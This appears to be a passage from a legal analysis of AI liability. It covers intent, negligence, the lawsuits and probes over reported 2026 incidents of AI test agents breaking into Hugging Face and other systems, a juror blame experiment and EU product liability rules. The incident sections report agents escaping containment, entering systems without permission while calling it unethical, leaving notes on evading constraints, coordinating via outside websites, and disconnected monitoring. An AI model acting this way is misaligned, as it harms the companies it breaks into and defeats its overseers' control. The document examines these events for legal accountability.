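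Lord Mance, dissenting in *Quoine*, asked instead what an honest and reasonable trader would have concluded on seeing the trades. Under that test, it would be easy to find that OpenAI had knowledge, since any engineer who had watched the agents on July 11 would have realized that they had no permission to be in Hugging Face's systems. But Lord Mance was using the test to undo trades that had given one side a windfall. It would be much harder to justify convicting real people because of what a hypothetical engineer would have noticed.

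Another technique is to add together what different employees knew. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a customer repeatedly withdrew more than $10,000 in cash by presenting several smaller checks at once, and the bank did not file the reports the law required. The appeals court approved a jury instruction that the bank knew everything its employees collectively knew. Otherwise, a company could escape liability by dividing the work so that nobody saw the whole transaction.

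This technique would help a claimant against OpenAI. One team had seen an agent online in May. Others presumably knew that the filters were off, or that the tests were about to resume. Together, these facts suggest that the company knew its agents could get out and might attack someone. But combined knowledge of a risk is not an intention to enter Hugging Face, and some courts refuse to combine employees' knowledge even to prove what a company knew. In 2010, a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. refused to let a jury combine several employees' innocent knowledge to prove that a contractor had knowingly made false claims for government money.

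Courts also treat people as knowing something if they deliberately avoided finding it out. In the leading US case, *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a manufacturer copied a competitor's deep fryer and then hired a lawyer to check for patents without mentioning the copying. The Supreme Court held that "willful blindness" requires more than recklessness or negligence. The defendant must believe that a fact is very likely true and take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it.

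By its own account, OpenAI meets neither requirement, because its staff did not understand what they saw in May. People familiar with its model training also told reporters that the tests produced so much data that employees sometimes struggled to keep up, which is different from choosing not to look. The case would change if emails showed that a manager had suspected the agents were attacking other companies and told staff not to check. Even then, a prosecutor would have a problem, because deliberate ignorance substitutes for knowledge, while the federal Act requires intentional access.

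The rule will become more useful as incidents accumulate, because a company that has lost control of its agents many times cannot easily deny believing it could happen again.

### Intrusions by other companies' models

By September 9, Anthropic had also disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real systems during security tests. Cohen and colleagues report that Anthropic found the first three by reviewing its records after OpenAI's announcement, and that two of the three affected organizations had not noticed the intrusions. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests, according to CNN in August 2026 and The Indian Express in September.

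Anthropic had told its models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error left them connected. In a September 2026 assessment of the four incidents, the company concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment. By contrast, Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that, according to a complaint against OpenAI, outside investigators found that some of its agents had described their conduct as "out of scope and unethical" in their written reasoning.

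This difference would matter if courts ascribed intentions to programs, as Ayres and Balkin sometimes would. A human security tester who honestly believes that a target is part of an exercise does not intend unauthorized access. Anthropic's models resemble that tester, though not a very careful one, while some of OpenAI's resemble an intruder who knows that access is unauthorized. A court could therefore reach opposite results for the two companies, even though their precautions failed in much the same way.

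The rule would also encourage developers to reduce their liability by training models to leave such remarks out of their reasoning, which would make the models harder to supervise without making them safer. It makes more sense to use the written reasoning as evidence of what employees could have discovered by reading it.

### Negligence when the exact path is a surprise

Hugging Face would have an easier case in negligence, which does not require proof of what anyone at OpenAI intended. It would have to show that OpenAI owed it a duty of care, took too little care and caused foreseeable harm of a kind that the law compensates.

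California, where OpenAI is based, starts from a general duty to use ordinary care to avoid injuring others. The English case *Home Office v Dorset Yacht Co* (1970) is a useful comparison on how far such a duty extends. Several young offenders left an island camp at night while the officers in charge of them slept, and damaged a yacht moored nearby. The House of Lords held that the government could owe the yacht's owner a duty of care, because boys trying to get off an island were obviously likely to take a boat.

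The internet has no neighborhood to limit the duty in this way, but Hugging Face was a predictable target for agents looking for the answers to an AI test, because it hosts AI datasets.

The test was supposed to measure what the models could do without filters, so leaving them off was not necessarily careless, but it did make good containment more important. According to The Next Web, OpenAI later reported that its usual safeguards made models more than a hundred times less likely to compromise infrastructure. A company that gives up that much protection for a test should expect to spend heavily on isolation and monitoring.

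OpenAI looks weakest on monitoring. The May incident was a warning, and there is evidence of others. In a letter, fifteen state attorneys general (Iowa Attorney General, 2026) cited press reports that monitoring systems had been disconnected in earlier tests and that an agent had left notes about how to escape OpenAI's constraints. The best evidence of carelessness is probably that OpenAI restarted the tests in July without understanding the May incident.

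An alarm on July 10 could have prevented most of the harm. Hugging Face had already stopped the intruder by July 19, so the few more days OpenAI took to notice the intrusion mainly prolonged the uncertainty about who was responsible.

OpenAI could reply that the route the models took was unforeseeable, since it relied partly on software flaws that nobody had reported. Courts generally require only that the kind of harm was foreseeable. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workers in Edinburgh left an open manhole unattended with paraffin lamps around it. A boy knocked a lamp into the hole, causing an explosion that nobody would have predicted, and was badly burned. The House of Lords held the workers' employer liable because burns were a foreseeable result of leaving lamps where children could play with them.

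Arithmetic supports this rule. Suppose a test environment has 200 routes out, each with a 1 in 200 chance of working. An engineer could rightly call any one route very unlikely to work, but if the chances are independent, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one will. If a company could escape liability whenever the successful route surprised it, it would almost never be liable, because it would already have closed the routes it expected.

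As with an animal's known tendencies, a lot depends on how broadly a court describes the harm. "Agents enter outside computers without permission" is a reasonable description, since OpenAI isolated the test to prevent that. Mishcon de Reya expects the publicity around the intrusion to make it harder for the next company in this position to plead ignorance.

The type of loss may be a bigger obstacle than foreseeability. Courts often refuse to award damages in negligence for purely financial losses. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), California's Supreme Court rejected claims by businesses that had lost customers because of a nearby gas leak but had suffered no injury or property damage. Hugging Face's known costs are mostly for investigation, rebuilding and new credentials. It could argue that the intruder damaged its machines by corrupting them, but a court might not accept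 that. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act fits these losses best because it expressly counts the cost of responding to an intrusion as a loss, but it requires intent.

Under strict liability, a plaintiff would not have to prove a lack of reasonable care, but a court would first have to decide that testing models that can hack is an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting.

### The lawsuits

Hugging Face did not sue OpenAI over the intrusion. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI to publish the agents' records and commit $100 million, but The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* points out that neither request was a lawsuit. OpenAI has since given Hugging Face access to its models for defensive security work. A victim that works with an AI developer may have good commercial reasons not to sue it, and in that case tort law does little to deter the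 developer.

On September 29, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in San Francisco under California's computer crime law, which applies to anyone who "knowingly and without permission" accesses a computer or causes someone else's access to it. Because it covers causing access, the state law fits a developer better than the federal wording does, but LASST still has to prove knowledge. It alleges that OpenAI knew its agents were out of control before the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*.

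LASST also cites the California statute that bars defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. This prevents OpenAI from blaming the agents, but it does not prove that anyone at OpenAI knew what the agents were doing. If "knowingly" means knowing about this intrusion, LASST will probably lose on that point. It has a better chance if a court decides that knowing the agents were already breaking into other systems is enough.

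LASST's second difficulty is that it does not own the computers. It is therefore suing under California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets people sue over a business's violations of other laws if they have lost money or property themselves. LASST says it lost staff time, because its employees spent dozens of hours briefing regulators and the public about the intrusion. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023. LASST wants a court order against further intrusions and has not asked for damages. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI calls the lawsuit "completely without merit".

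California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", arguing that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI told his office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta alleges that the company had made only 27 of these incidents public.

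Bonta avoids the problem of intent by not accusing OpenAI of hacking. One claim is that OpenAI misled the public about how safely it ran its tests, which depends on statements that people at the company wrote. The other is public nuisance, an interference with rights that a whole community shares. A defendant's knowledge may still matter in a nuisance claim. In a 2017 case about lead paint, a California appeals court held manufacturers liable because they had promoted the paint for use inside homes while knowing it was dangerous. Bonta therefore emphasizes what OpenAI knew about its models, which is much easier to prove than an intention to attack Hugging Face.

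The size of the penalty depends on how the court counts violations. Bonta is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, OpenAI's company and its foundation. If each of 80 incidents counted once, the total would be $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. If the court counted every user who saw a misleading statement, the total could be enormous. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations and to change how it runs its tests.

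OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The incidents at Anthropic, Meta and Google support his description, but they are a weaker defense in court because a whole industry can be careless, as the tugboat owners without radios learned. The incidents also make it harder for any of these companies to call the next intrusion unforeseeable.

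### Investigations in the United States and Europe

The attorneys general who wrote to OpenAI on August 3 asked it to preserve all documents about this and any earlier intrusions, including records of employees' concerns about safeguards. They also demanded that it stop this type of testing until it could show that it was able to test safely. The request to keep documents may matter more, because anyone arguing a theory that depends on what people at OpenAI knew will need those records. Alabama followed with a subpoena under its consumer protection laws, announced on August 24 in the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026).

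Senator Richard Blumenthal wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on September 9 (Office of Senator Blumenthal, 2026). He said the break-ins "could be considered a federal crime", but did not say whose intent would make them one. He asked for a list of every incident in which agents had escaped, and asked when OpenAI had learned that agents were using outside websites to coordinate. He also asked why OpenAI had released a new model, GPT-6 Astra, that it described as "less monitorable". Senator Josh Hawley opened his own investigation and gave OpenAI until October 1 to answer 16 questions. He said the decision to continue testing after signs of trouble was reckless.

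On June 2, before the intrusion, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to prioritize hacking cases that involve AI. The order may have made a federal prosecution more likely. But as Alston & Bird notes, it does not extend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, so prosecutors would still need to find someone who intended the access.

Under the European Union's AI Act, companies that build the most powerful models must work out how those models could cause harm and take steps to limit it. The European Commission can fine a company up to 3 percent of its yearly sales for breaking these rules, even if the violation was negligent rather than intentional. In October, the Commission's AI Office sent formal requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic after deciding that the documents they had provided voluntarily were not enough (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain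 under human direction’*). On December 4, Bloomberg reported that formal investigations of both companies could open that month or in January. The Commission said only that it was still assessing their replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

The companies' best defense in Europe is that the AI Act exempts research and the intrusions happened during tests. This defense doesn't depend on anyone's state of mind. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, but some lawyers doubt that the Act extends that far. One argument for the Commission is that research exemptions exist to let companies experiment on their own systems, and Hugging Face never agreed to be part of an experiment.

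## An experiment on how jurors redistribute a machine's blame

American juries in negligence cases often give each party a percentage of the fault, as the Miami jury did when it held Tesla 33 percent responsible. An AI system does not appear on the verdict form, so jurors who blame it must assign its share to a person or a company. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examines where that share goes.

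They recruited 199 Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and registered their hypotheses before collecting any data. Each participant acted as a juror in two of four invented accidents, all of which cost the victim $100,000:

- A fan cloned an influencer's voice with several tools, one of which used AI. A scammer played one of the recordings to her husband and convinced him that she had been kidnapped.
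- A man with a kidney condition ended up in the hospital after following an AI-generated diet and a friend's advice to fast.
- An editor uploaded a friend's unpublished novel to an AI system, which later reproduced long excerpts for strangers. The publisher canceled the book deal.
- A restaurant owner asked an AI system to fix his slow website, and it deleted his neighbor's business records from a server they shared.

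Participants first learned a simplified version of negligence, in which careless conduct counted as fault only if it had caused the harm and the harm was foreseeable. They then divided the fault three times. In the first round, they could assign it to the victim, the user, the AI system, or the company that had developed and deployed the system. Before the second round, they learned that the system could not bear fault, so they had to divide all the fault among the other three. Before the third, they learned rules for converting percentages of fault into money, and an on-screen calculator showed what each party would owe.

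### Where the machine's share went

In the first round, 36 percent of participants put some fault on the AI system in at least one of their two cases. Participants faulted it in 40 percent of verdicts on the leaked novel and 37 percent on the deleted records, but in only 16 percent on the kidnapping and 10 percent on the diet. The difference makes sense because the AI system itself leaked the novel and deleted the records. In the kidnapping case, nobody knew whether the AI tool had made the recording that the scammer used, and the AI's diet was safe without the fasting.

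One juror gave the system that deleted the records 65 percent of the fault because it had not checked with anyone first, and did not separately blame the company. Another gave the system 35 percent but reasoned that it could delete files only if the company's settings allowed it. Blaming the machine had little to do with seeing AI as humanlike. Participants who credited everyday AI systems with more self-control or feeling assigned the machine only slightly more fault, and the difference could be due to chance.

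Nguyen and colleagues call it "blame leakage" when the machine's share of the blame goes to the victim or the user instead of the company. Three jurors who divided the fault for the leaked novel identically in the first round illustrate how the researchers measure it.

| | Victim | Company | User | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First round, all three jurors | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Second round, juror A | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
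| Second round, juror B | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Second round, juror C | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

Juror A gave the machine's whole share to the company, so none of it leaked to the victim or the user. Juror B scaled up everyone's share in proportion. This counts as leakage on an "absolute" measure, because the victim and the user together bear eight points more than before, but not on a "proportional" measure. Juror C's verdict counts as leakage on both measures, because the company ended up with less fault than it had when the machine shared the blame.

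On the absolute measure, blame leaked in 71 of the 97 verdicts that had blamed the AI system (73 percent), including 40 in which some of it reached the victim. On the proportional measure, it leaked in 26 of 95 verdicts (27 percent), including 13 in which some reached the victim. These figures count the verdicts in which more than a small amount of blame moved, not how much moved. They also combine all four accidents, including two that the researchers wrote so that the company did not contribute to the harm. In those two, moving the machine's share to someone else may have been correct.

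The absolute measure rests on the view that a company should answer for its system's whole share of the blame, as an employer does for an employee's. Nguyen and colleagues do not fully commit to that view. The proportional measure looks more neutral but misses some of the worst cases. If the juror who gave the machine 65 percent and the company nothing had scaled up the remaining shares in proportion, the company would still have owed nothing, and the measure would have shown no leakage.

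### How much the design can show

Some of the change between rounds may reflect second thoughts rather than the removal of the AI system from the list. The survey reminded participants of their earlier answers, so misremembering does not explain the change, but no comparison group divided the fault a second time with the system still listed. Listing the system in the first round may also have encouraged participants to blame it, and real jurors never see that option. A better test would give some participants only the three-party form and compare their verdicts with the others' second-round verdicts.

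The participants were not typical jurors either. All had at least a bachelor's degree and had passed a test on the meaning of fault, and 94 of the 312 people who opened the survey gave up. Participants read a paragraph about each accident and short statements of what each party had done and could have prevented, whereas real jurors hear witnesses disagree about these points for days. They also decided alone. In a jury room, someone might point out that the company built the machine, which could reduce leakage, or the group might turn against a careless victim.

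Earlier experiments gave conflicting results on how readily people blame machines. *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2020) described crashes in which a car with two drivers killed a pedestrian. When a human and a machine both made mistakes, people blamed the machine less than the human. Ratings of blame and causal responsibility for the car or its maker averaged 68 out of 100 when both drivers were machines, but 57 when a human was supposed to supervise the machine. Awad and colleagues warned that juries might therefore be too lenient toward faulty automation. But in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), 50 participants gave an AI system an average blame score of 78 and its user 45.

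Neither experiment made people divide a fixed total, so blaming one party more did not require blaming another less. People may also look to the developer more readily when asked who should pay than when asked who is at fault. In *Who Should Pay When Machines Cause Harm*, Lima, Grgic-Hlaca and colleagues (2023) asked 572 people about damages in 37 scenarios. Participants held both users and developers responsible but expected developers to pay more.

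### What a few points of fault can cost

How much money a victim loses to leakage depends on the state's apportionment rules. Under comparative negligence, a victim's award falls in proportion to their own fault, so a victim who is 3 percent at fault for a $100,000 loss can recover $97,000. Under contributory negligence, the same victim recovers nothing. Best and Donohue (2012), in *Jury Nullification in Modified Comparative Negligence Regimes*, counted five places that still used this older rule: Alabama, Maryland, North Carolina, Virginia and the District of Columbia.

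They also counted 32 states with a compromise rule, which reduces the award in proportion to the victim's share of the blame but bars recovery once that share reaches a cutoff, either 50 percent or just above it. If leakage raises a victim's share from 48 to 51 percent, the victim loses $3,000 under ordinary comparative negligence but the whole $52,000 award under the compromise.

A second set of rules applies when there is more than one defendant. Under several liability, each defendant pays only its own share, and the victim loses any share a defendant cannot pay. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the full award from any defendant at fault. That defendant can then try to recover the other defendants' shares from them. Some states allow the victim to collect the full award only from a defendant with most of the fault. The next table shows what the leaked novel's author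 would receive from each juror's verdict if the user had no money and the state used comparative negligence.

| Second-round verdict | Several liability | Joint and several liability | Joint and several liability from 51% fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Juror A (company 55%) | $55,000 | $90,000 | $90,000 |
| Juror B (company 47%) | $47,000 | $88,000 | $47,000 |
| Juror C (company 30%) | $30,000 | $75,000 | $30,000 |

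Jurors A and B differ only in how they redistributed the machine's 15 points. That difference costs the author $2,000 under joint and several liability, $8,000 under several liability and $43,000 under the 51 percent rule. Under contributory negligence, the author would receive nothing from any of the three jurors, because each put him at least 10 percent at fault.

### Whether jurors adjust their findings to the rules

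Jurors might change their percentages to help a victim when a rule has a sharp cutoff. In the third round, about a third of participants learned only the two proportional rules, and the rest each learned one rule with a cutoff. In the cutoff group, ten of 258 verdicts crossed the relevant line, nine of them in the victim's favor, compared with three of 131 in the comparison group. None of the four cutoff rules had a clear effect by itself. Together they increased the share of verdicts on the victim's side of the line by about 4 percentage points, with a margin of error from almost zero to 8 points.

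The jurors who moved a share of the blame across a threshold and explained why did not mention money. One raised the company's share for the leaked novel from 10 to 51 percent, assuming that the company had led the user to believe the manuscript would be safe, though this was not in the scenario. Another lowered the victim's share from 50 to 49 percent and gave the same reasons as before.

Real verdicts suggest that jurors do this more often. Best and Donohue examined 823 jury findings from 2001 and 2005. Juries put more than half the fault on the plaintiff in 21.9 percent of cases in states without a cutoff, but in only about 7.5 percent in states that bar recovery above 50 percent. In the states with the bar, the extra findings of lower percentages were concentrated between 40 and 50 percent, while findings of 25 percent or less made up 35 percent of the total, the same as in the other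 states. Lawyers in states with the bar may avoid taking weak cases to trial, but if that were the whole explanation, all the lower percentages should have been proportionally more common, and findings of 25 percent or less would have made up about 42 percent of the total.

*The Effect of Lifting the Blindfold From Civil Juries* (Leibman, Bennett and Fetter, 1998) describes an older experiment that found a similar effect. In it, 489 students watched a four-hour video of a trial over a car crash and deliberated in 84 juries. Juries assigned 44 percent of the fault to the defendants when they knew that a plaintiff more than half at fault would get nothing, and 34 percent when they did not know. About 38 percent of the informed jurors admitted that the rule had influenced them. The informed juries also made smaller awards, so plaintiffs recovered about the same amount on average in both groups.

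The experiments' designs may explain why their results conflict. The students learned the rule before choosing any percentages, whereas participants in the newer experiment had already answered twice and would have had to contradict themselves to adjust for it. Many of their verdicts were also too far from a cutoff for a small adjustment to matter. Among people who learned that a victim who is 50 percent at fault gets nothing, only 27 verdicts had put the victim's share between 50 and 70 percent, and three of those then dropped below 50. This is weak evidence that jurors leave such findings alone.

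The result for joint and several liability is more reassuring, because jurors seldom invented fault to make a company that could pay liable. They had found the company blameless in 58 verdicts before learning that rule, and they later assigned it some fault in only two of those.

### Making one careless party pay for all

Nguyen and colleagues propose that legislators impose joint and several liability when two or more parties carelessly deploy or use generative AI and together cause an injury that a court cannot divide between them. Nevada and Oregon generally limit careless defendants to their own shares of the damages, but they still apply joint and several liability to some kinds of pollution. A 2026 Colorado law on automated decisions instead divides fault between developers and deployers.

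The proposal would protect victims when blame shifts to a user who cannot pay. It would not restore what victims lose when blame shifts to them, and in 23 of the 97 verdicts it shifted only to them. It also would not help victims if jurors blamed the machine and found the company faultless.

The main objection is that a party with a tiny share of the fault could have to pay for other parties' fault. In *Walt Disney World Co. v. Wood* (1987), Aloysia Wood's fiancé rammed her vehicle on a theme park ride. The jury found him 85 percent at fault, Wood 14 percent and Disney 1 percent. Disney's share of the $75,000 loss was $750, but it had to pay $64,500. Florida's Supreme Court upheld the judgment by four votes to three. Justice Grimes, writing for the majority, saw the logic of Disney's position but thought the legislature should decide whether to abolish the rule.

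Supporters of the rule reply that a defendant with a small share of the fault can still be a cause of the whole injury, and that without the rule the victim has to bear a bankrupt defendant's share. Chief Justice McDonald, dissenting, pointed out that a victim with only one defendant always bears the risk that the defendant cannot pay, and he saw no reason to shift that risk just because a second defendant has money. He also warned that the rule could ruin a small business. Nguyen and colleagues accept that their proposal might slow down smaller AI companies, but they think stronger incentives to prevent harm and buy insurance are worth it.

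The opposite risk is that a slightly careless user who owns a house could owe the share of a developer who cannot pay. One compromise is to exempt minor contributors. A 1999 Florida statute, published by the Florida Senate, did this for defendants no more than 10 percent at fault in cases where the plaintiff was also at fault. That exemption would have spared Disney, but it creates another cutoff at which one percentage point of fault can greatly change what a defendant owes.

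A more direct remedy would be to tell jurors to count the AI system's share as the company's. Courts already do this with employees. In a 2021 Pennsylvania case, a jury found an employee 19 percent at fault and the employer 45 percent, and the court added the two together. This would prevent leakage to victims as well as to users, and no company would have to pay for a stranger's carelessness. Jurors would still have to decide what "fault" means for a machine that owes nobody a duty of care, and some would probably assign it less once they knew the company would pay.

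## The European Union's product liability rules

Under the European Union's new product liability rules, if a defective product and another person's carelessness together injure someone, the manufacturer has to pay in full. Only fault on the victim's side can reduce the award. These rules largely prevent the problem in the juror experiment, where the novelist could lose thousands of dollars because jurors shifted some of the blame to a user with no money.

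The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) contains the rules and replaces a directive from 1985. As a directive, it requires the EU's 27 member countries to pass matching national laws by December 9, 2026. It applies to products that reach the market, or that a business first puts to use, after December 8, 2026. The original wording set that date a day later, so neither the old rules nor the new ones covered products launched on December 9. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected the date.

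Liability under the Directive is strict, although the victim still has to prove a defect.

### Software as a product

The Directive's definition of a product expressly includes software, whereas American judges are still deciding whether a chatbot is a product. According to the Directive's recitals, the explanatory notes that precede its articles, software is covered whether people install it or use it over the internet, and the developer of an AI system counts as a manufacturer.

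Information, however, is not a product, and the recitals give the content of media files and e-books as examples. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice similarly held, under the old rules, that a newspaper was not a defective product when its column told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. If a chatbot recommends a dangerous drug dose, its developer could argue that the answer is information, like the column. The patient could reply that the answer came from running the software, which the recitals recognize can cause damage "through its execution". The patient has the better argument when the fault lies in how the system works, because the developer can correct the system.

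The Directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A researcher who publishes a model for anyone to download would not be liable under these rules, but a company that built the model into a robot and sold the robot would be liable for the model's defects.

### Learning and updates after the sale

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. This test is close to the consumer expectation test that Florida applied to Tesla, and victims do not have to propose a reasonable alternative design. Courts must consider foreseeable use, including some misuse, such as a machine operator's lapse of concentration. A warning does not make an otherwise defective product safe, so a disclaimer like the ones that helped OpenAI in Mark Walters's lawsuit would be a weak defense.

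Courts must also consider how a product's ability to keep learning after the sale affects its safety. According to the recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product able to "develop unexpected behaviour" remains liable if that behavior causes harm. The same test covers manufacturing and design defects, so it does not matter which kind a learned error is.

Manufacturers can usually avoid liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the product reached the market. The Directive removes this defense if the defect comes from software, an update or the lack of a necessary safety update, provided the cause was within the manufacturer's control. A product stays within its manufacturer's control for as long as the manufacturer can send it updates.

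The Directive does not require anyone to provide updates, but it makes withholding them expensive. A company might therefore give up its ability to update old products so that they are no longer under its control. That would be bad for safety, although a court could decide that a connected robot nobody can repair was defective from the start.

### A claim over a home robot

Suppose that a family in Munich buys a home robot in March 2027. The manufacturer is in South Korea, and an importer in Hamburg brought the robot into the EU. In June 2028 the manufacturer sends out an update that lets its robots move faster. A week later, while carrying dishes, the robot drives into Lena, a visitor standing in the kitchen. She falls on her bag and breaks her wrist, her phone and her laptop.

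Lena can sue the manufacturer even though she did not buy the robot. She can also sue the importer, so she does not have to bring a lawsuit in South Korea. If the manufacturer built another company's defective navigation program into the robot, that company is liable too. Lena can recover the full amount from any of them. The shop that sold the robot is liable only if it fails to name a responsible company in the EU, or its own supplier, within a month of Lena's request.

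The Directive covers some of her losses and not others.

| Loss | Amount | Covered |
|---|---|---|
| Medical treatment and lost wages | €9,000 | Yes |
| Phone, used privately and for work | €900 | Yes |
| Recovering family photos from the phone | €300 | Yes, if she had no free backup |
| Recovering work files from the phone | €600 | No |
| Laptop, used only for work | €1,500 | No |

She can therefore claim €10,200, plus compensation for pain and suffering if national law provides it, as German law does. The Directive also covers psychological harm if a doctor recognizes it as a medical condition. Victims no longer bear the first €500 of property damage, as they did under the old rules (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*).

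Lena must prove that she suffered these losses, that the robot was defective and that the defect caused the losses. Her medical records and receipts prove the losses, but the manufacturer has most of the evidence about the robot. She can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose it if she first shows that her claim is plausible, perhaps with a medical report, her host's account of the accident and the update notice. She might request the robot's log, the update's test results and reports of similar accidents. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and it can protect trade secrets. It can also require the manufacturer to present the evidence in a form she can understand, rather than as raw sensor data.

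She may not have to prove the defect directly. The court must presume that the robot was defective in any of these situations:

- the manufacturer fails to disclose the relevant evidence
- Lena shows that the robot broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury
- she shows that an obvious malfunction during foreseeable use caused the injury

A robot driving at full speed into someone standing in plain view is probably as obvious a malfunction as a bottle exploding. If the robot had instead reversed into Lena while she walked behind it, which is how the delivery robot in Tempe hit Trudy Perez, the manufacturer could argue that even a safe robot might have hit Lena.

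Lena would then need a different presumption, which covers claims that are excessively difficult to prove because of technical complexity. The recitals give machine learning as an example, and she would not have to explain how the robot's AI works. She would only have to show that a defect, or its link to her injury, was likely. Suppose the manufacturer's records show that these robots hit people four times per million hours of use before the update and twelve times afterward. At the old rate, four of those twelve collisions would have happened anyway, so on these figures alone there is about a two in three chance that the update caused hers. National courts often require a higher probability, but two in three should count as "likely".

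If the injured guest establishes the defect, and her injury is of a kind that such a defect typically causes, the court must presume that the defect caused it. A broken wrist is a typical injury from a robot that fails to stop for people. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions, for example with a log showing that another guest pushed the robot into her.

### The manufacturer's defenses

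The manufacturer cannot argue that the robot was safe when the family bought it, because the manufacturer supplied the update that caused the problem. It also cannot rely on the robot's terms of use, since the Directive does not let contracts limit what a company owes an injured person. Proving that the robot met every legal requirement is not a defence either, unless one of those requirements caused the defect.

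The manufacturer would still owe Lena the full amount if the host had carelessly left the robot in its fastest mode. But the court could reduce the award if Lena had been careless herself, perhaps by teasing the robot with her foot. If it found her a quarter at fault, it might lower the award from €10,200 to €7,650.

The case is harder if the manufacturer had already sent out a repair and the host had not installed it. A manufacturer is generally not liable for the lack of a safety update that the owner failed to install. But here the manufacturer's earlier update created the danger, so Lena could argue that the host's failure was only a third party's contribution to the accident. Such a contribution would not reduce her compensation. If the host had been injured instead, the court could reduce the award because of that failure.

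The manufacturer can also argue that science could not have discovered the defect, which lawyers call the development risk defense. This defense depends on the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time rather than on what the company knew, so, unlike the scienter rule for dogs, it does not reward a company for avoiding tests. The relevant period continues while the manufacturer controls the robot. If researchers published a method of finding the fault in early 2028, it would count against the manufacturer, even though nobody knew of the method when the family bought the robot.

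The manufacturer has to prove that nobody could have discovered the defect, so it is not enough that nobody can predict how retraining will change a neural network. In this example, a long enough trial in furnished kitchens would have shown that the faster robots hit people more often, and the manufacturer cannot use the cost of that trial as an excuse. The defense is stronger for a fault that appears only in rare conditions that no known test would reproduce. Victims bear the loss in such cases, so the Directive is less strict than the pure strict liability that Guerra and colleagues analyze.

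Lena has three years to sue from when she knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who was liable. Her right expires ten years after the robot reached the market, or after 25 years if an injury was slow to appear. An ordinary update does not restart the ten years, but a substantial modification does. If no safety law defines "substantial", the change must alter the product's performance, purpose or type in a way not foreseen in the original risk assessment, and must create a new hazard, change the existing one or increase the risk. According to the recitals, an AI system's continued learning can amount to such a modification.

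### Which countries have passed the law

Hungary, Lithuania and Croatia had passed laws to implement the directive by August 2026, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Twelve other countries had drafts, while Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. Germany's parliament passed its law on October 8. As of December 4, the Austrian justice ministry's draft had not yet become a government bill, according to Januschewsky.

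If Lena's accident had happened in Vienna and Austria had not yet put the Directive into national law, she would be in a weaker position, because a directive does not generally give one private party rights against another until a country has done so. Austrian courts would have to interpret existing Austrian law in line with the Directive as far as that law's wording allowed, and Lena might have a claim against the Austrian state for missing the deadline.

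Countries generally may not make their rules stricter or more lenient than the Directive, but they can drop the development risk defense under certain conditions. Finland has long excluded the defense and will continue to, whereas Germany keeps it except for genetically engineered products. The Finnish and Swedish drafts appeared to make it easier for victims to use the presumption for complex cases. Reed Smith notes that the Directive does not expressly allow this, so courts may have to decide whether it is lawful.

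### Electronic persons and strict liability for operators

The Directive came out of a European debate that had considered more ambitious changes. In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, to consider creating a legal status for robots in the long run. The most sophisticated robots could become "electronic persons" responsible for paying for the damage they caused. A robot owns nothing, so this would have worked only if each robot had insurance or a fund behind it. Without a generous minimum for that coverage, a company could have limited its losses to whatever it chose to set aside. The Commission never proposed such a status.

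In 2020 the European Parliament called for strict liability for the people and companies that operate high-risk AI systems, according to its *AI liability directive*, a history of the legislation. Other operators would have been liable only if they were at fault. A person injured by a high-risk system could have claimed against its operator without proving a defect or carelessness. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) objects that strict liability might be disproportionate for ordinary users with no technical expertise.

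### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in September 2022, was more modest. It would have left each country's fault rules in place but made them easier for victims to use. Silicon Republic's *EU withdraws its AI Liability Directive* gives the example of such a victim who suffers discrimination when an employer uses AI to recruit staff.

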